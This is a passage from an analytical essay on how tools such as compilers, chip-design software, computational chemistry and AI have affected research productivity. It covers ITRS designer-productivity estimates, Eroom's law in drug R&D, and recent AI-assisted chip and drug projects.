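Reuse is a more serious problem for the argument. A programmer who reuses someone else's finished component avoids both the essential and the accidental work in it. Brooks saw this, and his first recommendation was to buy software instead of writing it wherever possible. Brad Cox, who put Brooks's essay online, thought reuse could go much further. He founded a company based on his strong disagreement with the essay's main conclusion, and argued for a trade in interchangeable software components.

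Code reuse remained modest for a long time. *Ch 17* (1999), a lecture outline of Brooks's later answer to his critics, reports that about 30% of the code in programs by experienced programmers with private libraries was reused. If finding and fitting in that code took no effort, and writing each remaining line took equal effort, 30% reuse would make the work only 1.4 times faster, and a tenfold gain would require 90% reuse.

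Public collections of free libraries have since made reuse routine. In an online discussion of the essay, the user mpweiher writes that large-scale reuse was a "pipe-dream" in 1986 and is now a reality. mpweiher also quotes Brooks as doubting, at a conference in 2007, that any single technique had yet brought a tenfold gain. Both can be true because the libraries are the work of many thousands of people over decades, and a programmer still has to choose among them and make them work together. By letting people share finished work, free libraries may have saved more labour than any later programming language.

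### Whether software productivity kept growing

Measuring productivity over time requires a stable unit of output, and compilers changed how much a line of code produced. Backus found that one FORTRAN statement produced seven instructions on average, so a programmer who wrote as many lines a day as before produced seven times as many instructions. Counting lines of code would miss this gain, while counting instructions would capture it but also credit programmers with extra output whenever a compiler produced longer code. At General Motors, Ryckman found that direct comparisons soon became impossible because people used the savings to write larger and more complex programs.

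Experts' estimates therefore have to serve as a rough guide. The outline of *Ch 17* lists several for the rise in productivity. Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, put it at threefold, and the consultant Edward Yourdon put it at fivefold. Another consultant, Tom DeMarco, did not believe it had reached tenfold. If these estimates are roughly right, productivity kept rising well after the first compilers. The estimates cover methods and equipment as well as languages, so they don't show how much the languages contributed.

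FORTRAN itself appears to have raised programming productivity once, without making it grow faster afterward. The cost of programming fell within a few years of 1957, and Brooks expected later languages to bring smaller gains because the first ones had removed the largest accidental difficulties. A fivefold gain is still large, since a programming staff that grows by 4% a year needs about 41 years to become five times as large.

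Compiler optimisation kept improving and may have had a small growth effect. But it contributed only a few per cent a year, and the comparison of the 2010 and 2020 compilers suggests that this contribution is shrinking.

### More people able to program

FORTRAN also changed who wrote programs. Backus and his team wanted engineers and scientists to be able to program the computer themselves. By 1957, several groups with no programming experience had completed FORTRAN courses of one to three days.

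At General Motors Research, 15 to 20 full-time programmers were the bottleneck for everyone who needed the computer. Ryckman and his colleagues expected FORTRAN to make these programmers more productive, but thought it more important that other groups could learn to program. Eight months after the compiler arrived, FORTRAN programs made up 40% of the computer's workload. Many were old assembly programs that staff had converted, but a larger part came from the other groups. Ryckman estimated that the workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if the original programmers had continued alone in assembly language.

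This is good evidence that the tool enlarged the workforce, though it comes from one industrial laboratory and from a man who considered FORTRAN a major success. The threefold figure combines the effects of faster programming and more programmers. It also measures computer use, which can grow faster than useful results, especially when many users are beginners.

The newcomers to programming at General Motors already worked there, so FORTRAN didn't increase the number of researchers the way the émigré chemists did. It let more of the existing staff do a task that had previously required a specialist. In the terms of Jones's model, the compiler substituted for people at one task, writing machine instructions, and complemented people who knew what they wanted to calculate. It also spread much faster than the émigrés' influence, which took decades to peak. By 1958, FORTRAN was producing more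 than half of the new instructions for about 66 of IBM's model 704 computers.

Later languages opened programming to still more people. Visual Basic let users assemble a program's windows and buttons with a mouse, and Proebsting summed up its appeal as "Windows for the masses".

The evidence supports a one-time drop in the cost of programming and a lasting increase in the number of people who could use a computer for research. None of these figures shows whether jet engines, weather forecasts or reactors, which engineers and scientists were working on with FORTRAN by 1958, improved at a faster yearly rate. FORTRAN also made some projects practical for the first time. Researchers at IBM were writing a program to prove theorems in geometry, which they expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions. According to Backus, some people writing programs of this kind felt the task would have been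 virtually impossible if they had also had to deal with machine code.

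## Chip design software from 1990

Around 1990, chip designers began to use software similar to a compiler. A chip is a pattern of transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wires between them. Designers usually count logic gates, groups of about four transistors that perform one simple operation, such as sending a signal only when both inputs carry one. Electronic design automation (EDA) software helps engineers turn a description of what a chip should do into the exact shapes that a factory prints on silicon. As with FORTRAN, the software took over translation that people had done by hand. The chip industry published year-by-year estimates of the labour this saved.

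### From description to layout

An engineer starts by describing the circuit in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. At the usual level of detail, the register-transfer level (RTL), the description specifies which numbers the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. The engineer can write the sum of two numbers in one line, without describing any logic gates.

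A synthesis program then converts the RTL into a network of gates. There are many ways to build the same function. An adder, for example, can be small and slow or large and fast. The program looks for a small version that still finishes in time.

In the next steps, placement and routing, the software gives every gate a position on the chip and draws the wires between them in several layers. Long wires delay signals and waste power, so a poor arrangement makes a worse chip even if the gates are the same. There are far too many arrangements to try, so the programs use shortcuts that find good layouts, though rarely the best one.

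Engineers verify the design at each of these steps. They simulate the circuit to see whether it does what they intended, and use other programs to check that signals arrive on time and that the shapes obey the factory's rules. Mistakes are much more expensive than in ordinary software. By 2007, preparing a factory to make a new chip cost millions of dollars, and a design error could force the company to pay that again.

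### Designer productivity, 1990 to 2007

Kahng and Koushanfar's *Evolving EDA Beyond its E-Roots* credits EDA with raising designers' productivity by "many orders of magnitude" over five decades. More detailed figures come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which the chip industry used to guide research and investment. Its design working group asked Gartner/Dataquest, a market research firm, to measure how many gates a designer could complete in a year and to estimate how much each major innovation had added. The results up to 2007 appear in ITRS's *Design* (2007).

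| Year | Innovation | Productivity multiplied by | Gates per designer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | RTL design (starting point) | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Automatic placement and routing by the design team | 1.4 | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from RTL to layout | 1.6 | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 4.4 | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 1.4 | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from RTL to layout | 1.6 | 91,000 |
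| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 1.4 | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling at a higher level than RTL | 1.6 | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of blocks of more than a million gates | 3 | 600,000 |

Productivity rose by a factor of 600,000 / 4,000 = 150 over 17 years, or about 34% a year (150^(1/17) = 1.34). The working group printed 39.6%, which would have produced a gain of about 290-fold. A 150-fold gain over 15 years is almost exactly 39.6% a year, so someone may have miscounted the years. ITRS's *Design* (2009) also gives 39.6% for 1990 to 2009, although its table implies 35%.

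Reuse of earlier blocks accounts for a gain of 4.4 × 1.4 × 3, or about 18-fold. The other five innovations together account for about 8-fold. The two gains multiply to roughly 150-fold because each innovation raises the productivity that designers had already reached. The 1995 gain, one of the five, came from letting a single engineer do all the tasks needed to complete a block, which was not a change in software. Excluding that change, new tools account for only about a 5-fold gain, or 10% a year.

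Reuse was as valuable in chip design as Brooks expected it to be in software. But a gate copied from an older chip counts as much as a new one, so the table measures how many gates designers deliver, which can be far more than they design. In the 2009 edition, productivity doubles again to 1.2 million gates, this time because chips contain many identical processors.

Extra gates may also be worth less than earlier ones. The working group cites a rule, notorious in consumer electronics, that the number of transistors grows exponentially while a product's usefulness grows only linearly. Measured by usefulness, designers' productivity rose much less than 150-fold.

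Several signs suggest that the estimates depend more on judgement than on measurement. Gains of exactly 38.9% and 63.6% each occur twice in the table. ITRS's *Design* (2001) had forecast the gains for 2003 and 2005, and the 2007 edition lists the same numbers as gains already achieved. The 2001 edition forecast a 37.5% gain in 2003 from an "intelligent testbench". The 2007 edition attributes that gain to a verification suite and forecasts another 37.5% gain from the intelligent testbench in 2011.

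The working group also had a reason to estimate past gains generously, because large gains strengthened its argument that the industry invested too little in design tools compared with manufacturing. It warned that without new tools, the industry's long record of progress would end.

Still, the numbers could be too low. A Japanese roadmap group estimated that a designer in 1999 could complete 360,000 gates of new logic a year, or 720,000 with reuse, which is 6 to 12 times the Dataquest figure. The level of productivity is therefore uncertain by about a factor of ten. The growth rate is more reliable only if the 1990 estimate was wrong by a similar factor.

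### What the chips would have cost

The working group used these figures to estimate what chips would have cost to design without the new methods. Its model is simple:

labour cost = cost of one engineer per year × number of gates / gates per designer-year

A second formula does the same for the cost of software licences. In 1990 an engineer cost $181,568 a year including overheads, and the software for each engineer cost $99,301. The model raises the cost of an engineer by 5% a year and the cost of software by 3.9%.

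For 2001, the working group considered a chip for a handheld organiser, with 3 million gates. At 91,000 gates per designer-year, it needed 33 designer-years. An engineer and the software they used cost about $460,000 a year by then, so the design cost about $15 million. At the 1990 rate of 4,000 gates, the same chip would have needed 750 designer-years and cost roughly $345 million, close to the working group's figure of $342 million.

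| Design | Logic gates | Estimated hardware design cost | Estimated cost without the innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld organiser, 2001 | 3 million | $15.1 million | $342 million |
| Portable consumer device, 2007 | 17 million | $15.5 million | about $900 million |
| Portable consumer device, 2009 | 31.6 million | $15.7 million | about $1,800 million |

The 2001 comparison adds no evidence beyond the productivity table, because the ratio of the two costs is just the ratio of 91,000 to 4,000. The later comparisons are harder to reproduce. Multiplying $15.5 million by the full 150-fold gain gives $2.3 billion, but the published figure is $900 million. The working group must have used assumptions that differ from the printed table and produce a smaller saving.

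Kahng, Lee and Li report later results from the same model in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*. With no innovation after 2000, design cost would have reached $1 billion by 2013. With the innovation that did occur, the estimated cost in 2013 was $45.4 million, including software. If innovation stopped in 2013, that cost would rise to $3.4 billion by 2028.

No company would have spent $900 million on the chip for a portable device. With the 2007 budget and 1990 productivity, a design team could have completed only about 113,000 gates instead of 17 million. The realistic alternative was a much simpler chip, or one filled with memory, whose repeated cells take little design work per transistor. The working group likewise wrote that without new tools, designs would have "less valuable content".

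The estimated actual cost of hardware design stayed near $15 million from 2001 to 2009 while the number of gates rose tenfold. Tools and reuse let designers put far more on the typical chip for the same money.

Other parts of the work then became bottlenecks. By 2001, verification engineers outnumbered designers two to one on microprocessor projects. In the model, the cost of writing the software that runs on the chip first exceeded the cost of designing the hardware in 2007, when the software cost $24 million. The software cost rose to $29.6 million in 2009.

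### Faster design and the pace of Moore's law

Even after these gains, the working group reported a "design productivity gap", meaning that the number of available transistors was growing faster than designers' ability to make good use of them. Designer productivity grew 150-fold in 17 years, doubling about every 28 months. Transistors per chip doubled about every 24 months, or 362-fold over the same period. A team that wanted to fill the largest possible chip with logic would therefore have had to grow to 2.4 times its original size. If productivity had stayed at its 1990 level, the team would have had to grow to 362 times its original size.

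Moore's law kept to about the same pace, even after 1997, when designer productivity is supposed to have more than quadrupled in one step. Design software may have prevented a slowdown without causing an acceleration.

Testing that reading requires separating chip design from research on making transistors smaller. Process researchers shrink transistors by developing better ways of printing fine patterns, new materials and more precise manufacturing. Chip designers decide what to do with those transistors. EDA mainly helps the designers, and even infinitely fast design wouldn't let a factory print smaller transistors. The steady pace of Moore's law is therefore weak evidence about design software either way.

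The main connection between the two jobs is money. A new chip factory is worth building only if customers have enough designs to fill it, and the working group warned in 2001 that without those designs the industry's cycle of investment was at risk. If logic chips had become too expensive to design, companies would have earned less from smaller transistors and had less to spend on the research behind Moore's law, an effort that rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Memory chips would still have benefited from smaller transistors, so without better design software progress would probably have slowed but not stopped.

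Kahng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the software prevented a slowdown. They ran versions of a leading placement and routing program released between 2010 and 2015 on the same three small designs. For a well-established manufacturing process, the 2010 version's layouts used 9% more power and 13% more wire than the 2015 version's. This is an improvement of about 2% a year, similar to the recent rate for compilers.

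The results were very different for a newer process with smaller transistors. On the one design that Kahng and colleagues report for it, the 2010 and 2012 versions each left more than 5,000 additional violations of the factory's rules and could not produce an acceptable layout, while the later versions could. The researchers describe their tests as examples, and one small design can't represent the industry. But the result suggests that new tools helped partly by making each new manufacturing process usable, a benefit that a table of gates per designer would not show.

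Design later fell further behind manufacturing. According to Kahng and colleagues, the density of leading chips has risen only 1.6-fold with each new process since 2007, although each process allowed a twofold increase. At that rate, chips would have about half the possible density after three new processes. Some of this shortfall may come from heat and reliability limits, which better design tools can reduce only partly.

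Companies also planned to use higher productivity mostly to design larger chips, not to finish designs sooner. The 2001 ITRS projected that the time to design a new system-on-chip (a chip that combines a processor with most of a device's other circuits) would fall only from 12 months in 2001 to 9 months in 2016. Over the same period, it called for a nearly hundredfold increase in transistors per designer-year.

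Shorter design times would still have been valuable. DARPA, the American military's research agency, set up a programme to cut the design time of some complex chips from years to months. Under one plan for the programme, it would fall from 130 weeks to 30. If every design took 100 weeks less, chips would reach the market sooner by almost one doubling period of Moore's law. This would be a level effect, a one-time gain that leaves the rate of progress unchanged, unless designers also learned faster from shorter projects.

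Whether design software changed the rate of progress therefore depends on which outcome is measured. If the roadmap's estimates are roughly right, tools and reuse made the amount of logic a team can put on a chip at a given cost grow faster for at least 17 years. Growth in transistors per chip did not visibly speed up. The evidence fits the view that design software helped prevent a slowdown in that growth, but does not prove it.

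### AI in chip design

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed attempt to use AI for placement. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained a system by trial and error to place memory and other large blocks. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google used the method for its own AI chips.

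Cheng, Kahng and colleagues challenged this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt missing parts of Google's method and tested it on public designs. A much older search method usually did better, and human experts and a commercial program often did too. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test left out the system's training on earlier chips and used far too little computing power.

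The reply identifies real differences between the two experiments, and Google's use of the layouts in its products shows that they were good enough to manufacture. But neither shows that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. That would require testing every method on the same modern chips with the same time and computing power, and Google's chip designs are confidential. Even if Google is right, AlphaChip speeds up only one step in a process that takes months or years.

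Language models work on an earlier step, the description of the circuit. NYU's Tandon School of Engineering reported that researchers led by Hammond Pearce designed a chip through conversations with GPT-4. Conventional software had always started from a description that people wrote or reused, so writing one was a new kind of task for a machine, although the researchers still guided the conversation.

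By 2026, companies were using language models on commercial chips. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026, describes how OpenAI's models improved circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that one new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. It also reports that the changes overall reduced gate area by about 13% in the chip's vector units and about 10% in its matrix units. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

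OpenAI also worked with the chipmaker AMD on its flagship GPU. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL code of important blocks that engineers had already optimised heavily, and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture and kept others for later versions. On blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains were below 10%.

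The 14% gain is the best result for individual blocks. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, applies it to the whole GPU design, which goes further than the results 凤凰网 describes. Even so, a gain of this size on an already optimised block is impressive. The placement and routing program that Kahng and colleagues tested took five years to reduce power by less than 14%, though the two measures differ.

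OpenAI estimates that the AMD work achieved about a year's normal design progress in less than five months, which would make it at least 2.4 times faster. OpenAI is assessing its own product, and no second team did the same work by ordinary methods for comparison. The estimate also covers only part of a chip project. If optimising blocks took a quarter of the total time and everything else stayed the same, speeding up that part 2.4 times would make the whole project only about 1.17 times faster.

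The claim for Jalapeño is larger. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time for such a chip. If so, either AI helped with much more than a few arithmetic circuits, or the project was quicker for other reasons, such as the chip having a narrower purpose than a general GPU. A comparison with typical projects can't distinguish between these explanations. One fast project is also weak evidence of whether successive generations of chips will improve faster.

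AI developers now want models to run the design software as well. OpenAI and Synopsys, a leading supplier of that software, plan a specialised model for this, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026). Such a model could try a change to the RTL, run synthesis and layout, read the results and try again, work that engineers have done between one program and the next. If it worked reliably, it would substitute for designers in several connected tasks and could shorten the waits between tasks.

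Nvidia already uses AI to design circuits, verify designs and test layouts. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, would like to ask a model for a new GPU and go skiing for a couple of days while it does the work, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. He said the company has not yet reached this goal.

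## Computational chemistry and the falling yield of drug research

Chemists, like chip designers, use software to test a design before anyone makes it. Computational chemistry software calculates how the electrons in a molecule are arranged and how much energy the molecule has when its atoms are in given positions. Chemists can use these energies to work out the molecule's shape, how much heat a reaction gives off and roughly how fast it goes.

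### From a specialist's calculation to a routine one

Physicists have known the governing equation since 1926, but it is far too large to solve exactly for most molecules. Its solution, the wave function, depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. A water molecule has 10 electrons, each with three coordinates, so recording the wave function at only 10 points along each coordinate would take 10^30 numbers.

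Density functional theory (DFT) uses the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space, instead of the wave function. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that this density determines a molecule's lowest energy. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, so the same coarse grid needs only 1,000 numbers. The proof does not provide the formula that turns a density into an energy. A year later, Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham showed how to calculate most of the energy and collected the unknown remainder in a single term, which chemists approximate. The computing work grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, compared with the seventh power for one of the most trusted wave-function methods. Doubling the size of a molecule therefore multiplies the work by about 8 instead of 128.

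Most chemists took up DFT only in the early 1990s, after Axel Becke and others had found better approximations for the unknown term. By then they also had convenient software. John Pople's group at Carnegie Mellon University had released the program Gaussian in 1970, when people who wanted such calculations usually wrote their own code. Users typed in the positions of the atoms and chose a method from a standard list, so chemists who were not specialists could do the calculations themselves, roughly as FORTRAN had let non-specialists write programs. The standard methods also made results from different laboratories easier to compare.

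Kohn and Pople shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2014 the journal *Nature* listed the 100 most cited scientific papers, and 12 concerned density functional theory (DFT), including two of the top ten. Citations measure how many people used the method, not how much they discovered with it, but in some cases the calculation clearly came before the discovery. In 2017 theorists predicted that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would conduct electricity without resistance close to room temperature, at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. Experimenters made the compound and by 2019 had measured the effect at about −20 °C, the highest temperature recorded for it at the time.

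DFT is less reliable for predicting reaction speeds, because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in that energy changes the predicted speed tenfold, and an error of 3, which is common, changes it about 160-fold. Chemists therefore still have to run the reaction to find out how fast it goes.

Chemistry as a whole has no agreed measure of progress comparable to transistors per chip, so the wide adoption of computational methods doesn't show whether the field sped up. Drug research has a rough measure, the number of new drugs that regulators approve.

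### Cheaper steps, fewer drugs per dollar

A typical drug project begins with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. Trials in people follow. Phase I mainly checks safety in a small group, Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III is meant to confirm the benefit in a larger group.

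New tools made the early steps of drug research far cheaper. In docking, a program fits a molecule into a pocket of the target protein in many positions and estimates how tightly it binds. DFT would be too slow for millions of molecules, so docking programs use cruder formulas. Combinatorial chemistry makes large families of molecules by joining the same building blocks in many combinations, and high-throughput screening uses robots to test them. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. The cost of screening a collection of molecules against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s, and the labour needed to work out a protein's structure with X-rays fell more than a thousandfold over fifty years.

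Drug research as a whole became much less efficient over the same decades. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. Over sixty years, that rate reduces the number of drugs per billion dollars by a factor of 2^(60/9), or about 100.

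That is 7.4% a year, close to the 6.8% that Bloom and colleagues found for chips. However, the chip figure is based on percentage growth, while Eroom's law counts new drugs. Spending grew, but approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. The decline would be even steeper if it were measured by percentage growth in the stock of available drugs.

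Scannell and his colleagues gave four explanations in 2012. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with old ones whose patents have expired, just as a new song would be hard to sell if everyone could get the Beatles' records almost free and never tired of them. Generic versions of old drugs often cost about a tenth of the original price. Their share of American prescriptions rose from about a third in 1994 to over 90%, which pushed companies toward diseases that earlier research had failed to treat.

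Their second explanation was the "cautious regulator". After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, a 1962 law tightened American drug requirements, and later scandals led to stricter ones. Third, companies tended to respond to problems by spending more, because returns had long been high and a big budget brought status. The fourth explanation, "basic research–brute force bias", was that people overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening improve the odds that a molecule will be safe and effective in patients.

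Scannell told Pablo Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that he still considers these explanations broadly right for the years up to 2010. He would rename the second one, because regulators probably reflect what society expects. Few people would want to return to the 1950s, when doctors treated many patients as experimental material.

The first three explanations involve money, markets and rules, so the tools may have worked well but failed to offset everything else. Without the tools, the yield might have fallen more than a hundredfold. The fourth explanation, however, implies that some of the apparent gains from the tools were never real. Scannell and Bosley built a model to find out how that could happen.

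### Screening volume and predictive validity

Every test before the human trials is a substitute for testing in patients. Scannell and Bosley define its predictive validity as how closely its ranking of drug candidates would match their ranking in patients. In their model, each candidate has a laboratory score y and a patient score, which nobody knows yet. Both scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation, ρ (rho), represents predictive validity. A candidate works if its patient score exceeds some threshold r. Screening more candidates lets a company set a higher pass mark for y, because it can reject more of them and still have some left.

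For a candidate with laboratory score y, the expected patient score is ρy, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) around it. So

chance that it works = 1 − Φ((r − ρy) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose that one candidate in 100 would work in patients, which puts r at 2.33. A company screens candidates with a test whose correlation is 0.4 and picks one that just reaches the top thousandth, where y is 3.09. The candidate's expected patient score is 0.4 × 3.09 = 1.24, with a standard deviation of 0.92. To work in patients, it would have to exceed its expected score by 1.19 standard deviations, which has a 12% chance of happening. The table repeats the calculation for other tests and larger screens.

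| Correlation with results in patients | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 30% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 45% | 61% |

Screening ten times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 12% to 18%. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 does the same without extra screening. With a nearly useless test, a hundredfold larger screen barely helps, since it mostly finds molecules that score exceptionally well on the test rather than ones that work as drugs. Combining a good test with a large screen greatly raises the chance of success, as the bottom right of the table shows.

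The table also shows how a less predictive test could cancel out a large gain in efficiency. If a company screens 100 times as many candidates but moves from a test with a correlation of 0.6 to one with 0.4, its chance of success falls from 28% to 25%.

Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern over much of the range they examined. Adding more tests of the same kind did not fully make up for weak tests either. In one example, where a tenth of candidates would work, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each success it found. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, needed 70, and a larger share of the candidates that passed were failures.

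They suspect that the average validity of the tests in use has declined because good tests become redundant once they have led to effective drugs. Researchers used animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure to find drugs that worked in people. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in the diseases. Advanced cancers and Alzheimer's disease remained, and their laboratory models are poor predictors of which drugs will work in people. Researchers keep using these models because they have nothing better.

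Older methods sometimes tested few compounds but had high validity. In the early 1970s, chemists working on drugs against stomach acid tested some candidates in live animals, where they could measure acid production, the drug's level in the body and its side effects together. Each round was slow but very informative. When companies later began by optimising how tightly a molecule bound to one protein, they often got molecules with other faults that they could not fix.

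The mathematics is sound, but the historical claim is a hypothesis. Nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, because that would mean giving large numbers of untested candidates to patients. Scannell and Bosley call any estimate an educated guess at best. Unlike the simpler idea that researchers have already found the easy drugs, the hypothesis explains why drugs kept failing in trials while scientific tools improved so much. Scannell and Bosley also object that people who favor the simpler idea often judge how easy a drug was to find by what it cost, which makes the explanation circular.

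Unlike the bottleneck in Amdahl's law, the bottleneck in their model can be a fast, cheap laboratory test, which holds back the whole project by sending the wrong molecules into expensive trials. Companies also have little financial incentive to improve such a test. A company can patent a molecule, but once early trials show that a target matters, competitors can pursue the same target without having paid for the test that identified it.

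### Whether the decline stopped after 2010

The number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that it has since "bumped around flat", though his earlier essay described a modest rise, with yearly approvals roughly doubling. He credits much of the change to genetics, which made it easier to match a disease mechanism with the patients who have it, especially in rare diseases and some cancers. In the model's terms, the laboratory tests for these diseases became more valid. But the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so the count of approvals overstates the improvement in treatment.

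Other measures are less encouraging. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It found that efficiency had stabilised but had not made a sustained recovery, because too many drugs still failed in late trials. It put the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion.

Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reviews the consulting firm's yearly studies of the largest drug companies. The average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rose 2.2-fold, from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. American consumer prices rose by roughly half, so the real increase was about 1.5-fold. Under Eroom's law, it would have been 3.2-fold. On this measure, too, the decline in yield has slowed a great deal but hasn't stopped.

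Deloitte also estimates the expected return on R&D spending, which fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022 and recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Most of the recovery comes from the new GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, without which the 2025 return would be 2.9%. A few very profitable drugs can raise returns even if research has not become more efficient.

### Drugs found with AI

Drug researchers also use AI to choose targets and design molecules. Scannell points out that much of what companies now call AI, including computational chemistry, has been part of drug research for decades.

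The best-known figures on the success of AI drug discovery come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), a Boston Consulting Group analysis. It found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I. According to a summary in ProMarket, an economics publication, the historical Phase I rate is about half, but the AI molecules' success rate in Phase II was about 40%, which is typical for that phase.

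If both results held and Phase III success did not change, the share of drugs that get from Phase I to approval would rise by a factor of 0.85 / 0.5, or 1.7. But the analysis covered only about two dozen molecules, and fewer had reached Phase II, so the 40% is very uncertain. Good results in Phase I suggest that AI designs molecules that the body tolerates, but Phase II is the first test of whether blocking a particular protein helps patients.

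Later evidence is consistent with this. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, quotes a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine* that found similar Phase II failure rates for drugs discovered with and without AI. None of the drugs discovered with AI had completed Phase III by then. IntuitionLabs also reports that Schrödinger, a software and drug company, stopped developing one of its molecules in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

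Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, summarises a review he wrote with Andreas Bender, Scannell and others. They compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage of drug development, and found that better success in trials, especially around Phase II, would help most. Yet much of the work on AI aims to find molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful. Public databases already list more than a million such molecules, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

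Shaywitz also discusses a similar argument by Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro. She thinks AI has become good at designing drugs, but often for the wrong targets. In 2024, just 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the industry's drug-target pairings, and each had more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Shaywitz adds that a drug can also fail because too little of it reaches the right tissue or because the trial was badly designed, so a failure in Phase II does not prove that the target was wrong.

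AI could improve predictive validity as well as volume. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that first develop a test capturing the relevant human biology and then use AI to get more out of it. He is much less hopeful about companies that choose a poor test because it is easy to automate, since AI trained on data from that test will only produce wrong answers faster.

The drug rentosertib will be an early test of whether AI can choose a good target. Insilico Medicine used AI to select both the protein to block and the molecule that blocks it. The drug is meant for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs whose cause is unknown. In a 12-week Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. That is promising, but only 18 patients received the highest dose,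 and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase III trial, which it called the first for a drug from generative AI. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives the design. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and give them the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, without patients or doctors knowing who receives which. The main measure is how quickly lung capacity declines over the year. A good result would show that AI can find a target and a molecule that help patients, but one drug is too few to show whether AI finds such targets more often than people do.

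### The steps that remain slow

Even if all 320 patients had enrolled on the first day, the full-year results could not be ready before September 2027. People first received rentosertib in trials around the start of 2022, so the drug took more than four years to reach Phase III.

For the industry as a whole, Evaluate's *Introducing the Pipeline-to-Patient Productivity Index (P3i)* puts the time from Phase I to approval at 9.3 years for 2016 to 2025. If the work before Phase I takes another five years, and AI eliminated all of it, the whole process would be only about 1.5 times faster (14.3 / 9.3). Evaluate also reports that 8.2% of drugs entering Phase I reach the market, or about one in 12. If better targets doubled that share, companies would need to test about six drugs in people for each approval, even if every trial took as long as before.

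Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Blekhman disagrees in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* and lists steps that AI hardly shortens. Researchers wait 12 to 18 months for a grant, breed mice for months and sometimes let them age before an experiment can begin. They also need approval for work on animals and people, and recruiting human participants can take years. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that built a laboratory to go from an AI design to experimental data in 24 hours. Its time savings came mostly from having its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby.

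Trials also have to last long enough for the disease to change. Shaywitz notes that more computing power cannot make Alzheimer's disease progress faster. Measuring an early biological signal could shorten trials, but researchers must first follow patients for years to show that the signal predicts their eventual outcomes.

Some of the delay is administrative, however, and people can shorten it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, development times fell when regulators were flexible, companies agreed on trial protocols in advance and funding was available immediately. According to Deloitte, the urgency faded after the emergency, and in 2024 the average duration of Phase III trials rose by 12%.

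## DNA sequencing since 1977

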